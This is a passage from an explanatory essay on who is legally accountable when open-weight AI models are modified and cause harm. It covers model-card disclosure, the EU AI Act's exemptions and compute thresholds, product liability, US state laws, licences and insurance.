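The safety figures differ partly because the most downloaded models tend to come from large developers, and partly because each team counted differently. Erfan and colleagues' tool also seems to have missed some information. It found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe, so its 9.8% figure may also be too low.

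Rao and colleagues found that about 85% of the risk sections had no substance, mostly because the developer had left the standard template unfilled. Only about 2% of all the cards described an actual risk. Chae and colleagues found that the documentation for even popular models often relies on vague warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without describing when it does so or how anyone tested it. Among their 500 models, those with more downloads weren't better documented, so popularity alone doesn't seem to lead developers to disclose more.

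Cards can also mislead. *Model Hubs and Beyond* evaluated 500 models that classify the sentiment of text and found that about 88% of their developers had overstated performance. Researchers could discover this because they were able to download and test the models. Publishing weights therefore makes false claims easier to catch, but it gives developers little reason to write good cards.

### The EU AI Act

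Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Open-source models get exemptions, which Open Future identifies as Articles 53(2) and 54(6). A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under an open licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other businesses. If such a developer is outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the data summary are still compulsory.

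A developer loses these exemptions if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Commission presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer also loses them if it charges for the model or allows only research or non-commercial use. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* notes that the guidelines aren't binding but will inform enforcement.

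The exemptions make sense for small projects, which could otherwise spend more time on paperwork than on the model. But they rest partly on the idea that an open model is already transparent, and the scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba suggest this is often wrong. Published weights don't reveal which safety tests a developer ran or what it decided to ignore.

The Act can apply to crowd-built models. According to Freshfields, a consortium or collaborative may count as a model's provider, depending on the case. A free model can also count as on the market if somebody releases it as part of a commercial activity. So there can be a legally responsible party in a group like BigScience, though a fine would be hard to collect if the group has no money.

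People who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that trained the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning falls below this threshold. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 calculations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is 1.6 × 10^23. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 4.4 × 10^18 calculations, or about 1/36,000 of the threshold, and removing a model's refusals can take even fewer.

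The threshold therefore measures how much computing went into a change, not how dangerous the change is. Fixed limits apply when the amount of computing used to train the original model is unknown. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these limits as a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Even someone who exceeds the limit has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

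In most cases, the person who removes a model's safeguards has no duties as its provider, and the original developer remains responsible only for its own model. The Act also provides for fines, but not for compensating victims, who have to seek compensation under other laws.

### European rules on software and defective products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using, and most of the other duties begin in December 2027. The Act has a category for open-source stewards, which are organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but regulators can't fine it. Volunteers who only contribute code have no duties under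 the Act.

A company that sells a product has the full duties under the Act, even if volunteers wrote most of the code. A company that substantially modifies an open program and puts it on the market becomes the manufacturer. This division seems fair because the company earns the money and chooses what to include. The Act's treatment of open-weight models is less clear, since its definition of free software requires open source code, and many developers of these models don't publish theirs in full.

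The new Product Liability Directive matters more to people who have been hurt. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost private data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

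The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose volunteers publish a language model, and a company fine-tunes it into a tool that calculates drug doses and sells it to hospitals. If the tool gives a child the wrong dose, the family can claim under the directive against the company but not the volunteers, even if the fault was already in the volunteers' model. If a company had published the original model as part of its business, the exemption probably wouldn't protect it, although it could argue that somebody else's changes caused the defect.

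This works well for ordinary products but poorly for deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses a model stripped of its safeguards to attack a hospital is liable, but the hospital may never find them. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a business that loses money to such an attack can't use it, whether the model was open or closed.

### State laws and voluntary promises in America

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at large AI developers. California's, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

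New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state exempts open-weight models, but the laws are unlikely to affect crowd-built ones. Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of the computing needed for California's law to apply. Both states penalise developers for failing to publish or report required information, or for making false statements, rather than for harm that someone else causes with an altered copy. Only the state can enforce these penalties, so victims must sue under ordinary injury law, which courts have barely begun to apply to modified models.

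The table summarises who answers when somebody modifies an open model and it causes harm.

| Law | Who answers for the modified model | What they face |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The modifier, but only after very heavy retraining | Fines |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The company that sells the resulting product | Fines |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The company that sells the resulting product | Compensation claims by individuals |
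| California and New York laws | Usually nobody; developers answer for their own breaches | State penalties |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can sue or fine a company for breaking the accord itself, but a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it could be breaking American consumer law, which forbids companies from deceiving customers.

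Such promises are common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary. A crowd would find it hard to make even a voluntary promise, because it has no board and nobody with the authority to sign for everyone.

### Can developers bind the people who modify their models?

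A developer can also try to control later use by contract. Meta and Google publish lists of forbidden uses for their open-weight models. But Chae and colleagues doubt that these policies are often enforceable. American courts are reluctant to hold people to terms that appear only behind a link, and someone who downloads a model may never have seen or accepted them. Standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for most of its Qwen models, grant such broad rights that they may override a separate list of forbidden uses.

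Open-source licences rely on copyright, which requires a human author. A court might decide that weights produced by a training program don't have one, in which case the developer couldn't enforce the licence through copyright. Even a valid usage policy does little when the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

People who work on open-source AI describe similar limits. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with contributors to a program for making deepfakes, which are fake but realistic images or videos of real people. Contributors felt they had little control over what others did with the program. The licence allowed anyone to use it for any purpose, and some thought the technology would spread whatever they did. The paper distinguishes between harm caused by how a program is built and harm caused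 by how people use it. Open code helps outsiders notice harm caused by a program's design but does little to prevent misuse.

The contributors could still decide which features to build, whom to help and what to allow in their own forums. The licence gave strangers the right to use the program, but it didn't oblige anyone to help them.

Engineers at companies often disclaim responsibility too. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Many didn't think it was their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines, and left them to whoever worked on the system before or after them. So employing people doesn't by itself make them feel responsible. The difference from open projects is that a court can hold the company responsible regardless of what its engineers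 think.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit works

Supporters of openness reply, with good reason, that liability is worth little if nobody outside the company can prove what happened. Suppose a fault in a closed model will cause €10 million of harm, and a €1 million precaution would prevent it. If victims can prove their case one time in twenty, the company expects to pay €500,000 and saves money by skipping the precaution. If they can prove it half the time, the company expects to pay €5 million and saves money by taking the precaution.

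The victims' expert can run the same version of an open-weight model and try to reproduce the fault, but the owner of a closed model controls the records and may have replaced the model by then. The Product Liability Directive partly addresses this problem. A court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. These powers could make companies with closed models considerably more accountable, but the rules are too new for any court to have used them.

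Records can also be an advantage of closed models, as OpenAI's logs were after the Hugging Face break-in. A court cannot obtain logs from someone who ran downloaded weights and kept none.

A bank or hospital supplier that deploys an open model can usually be held responsible for it. This may be better than suing the developer, because the deployer knows how people use the system and can test it for that purpose. But it fails when the deployer is anonymous, or is a small firm that goes bankrupt before it pays. It also gives the original developer less reason to fix a fault that reaches hundreds of products.

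Much of this has little to do with whether a crowd built the model. Moonshot and Z.ai are companies with named executives, and a court could in principle hold them responsible for an open-weight model. But they are in China, where an American or European victim may struggle to enforce a judgment. A regulator can cut off a foreign developer of a closed service from its customers and income, but blocking a website doesn't delete the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

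### What insurers do

Insurers have a financial reason to notice if one kind of model causes more claims, but their standard policy wordings don't distinguish open models from closed ones. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts policy wordings for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Its definition covers systems that learn from data and create content, regardless of who built them or whether the weights are public. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI.

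That doesn't prove the risks are equal. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and an insurer that excludes all AI doesn't need to work out which kind is riskier. Insurers could also charge different premiums for the two kinds without the public knowing. Specialists such as Armilla, which sells AI cover through the Lloyd's of London market, assess the system each customer uses. An open-weight model might be easier to insure in one respect, because it stays the same until the customer changes it.

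Several closed-model companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, promise in their contracts to cover business customers' legal costs in some copyright disputes. People who download free weights usually get no such promise, because open-source licences normally disclaim all liability. But IBM offers similar protection to paying clients who use its open-weight Granite models, so a developer can publish a model and still accept some responsibility for it.
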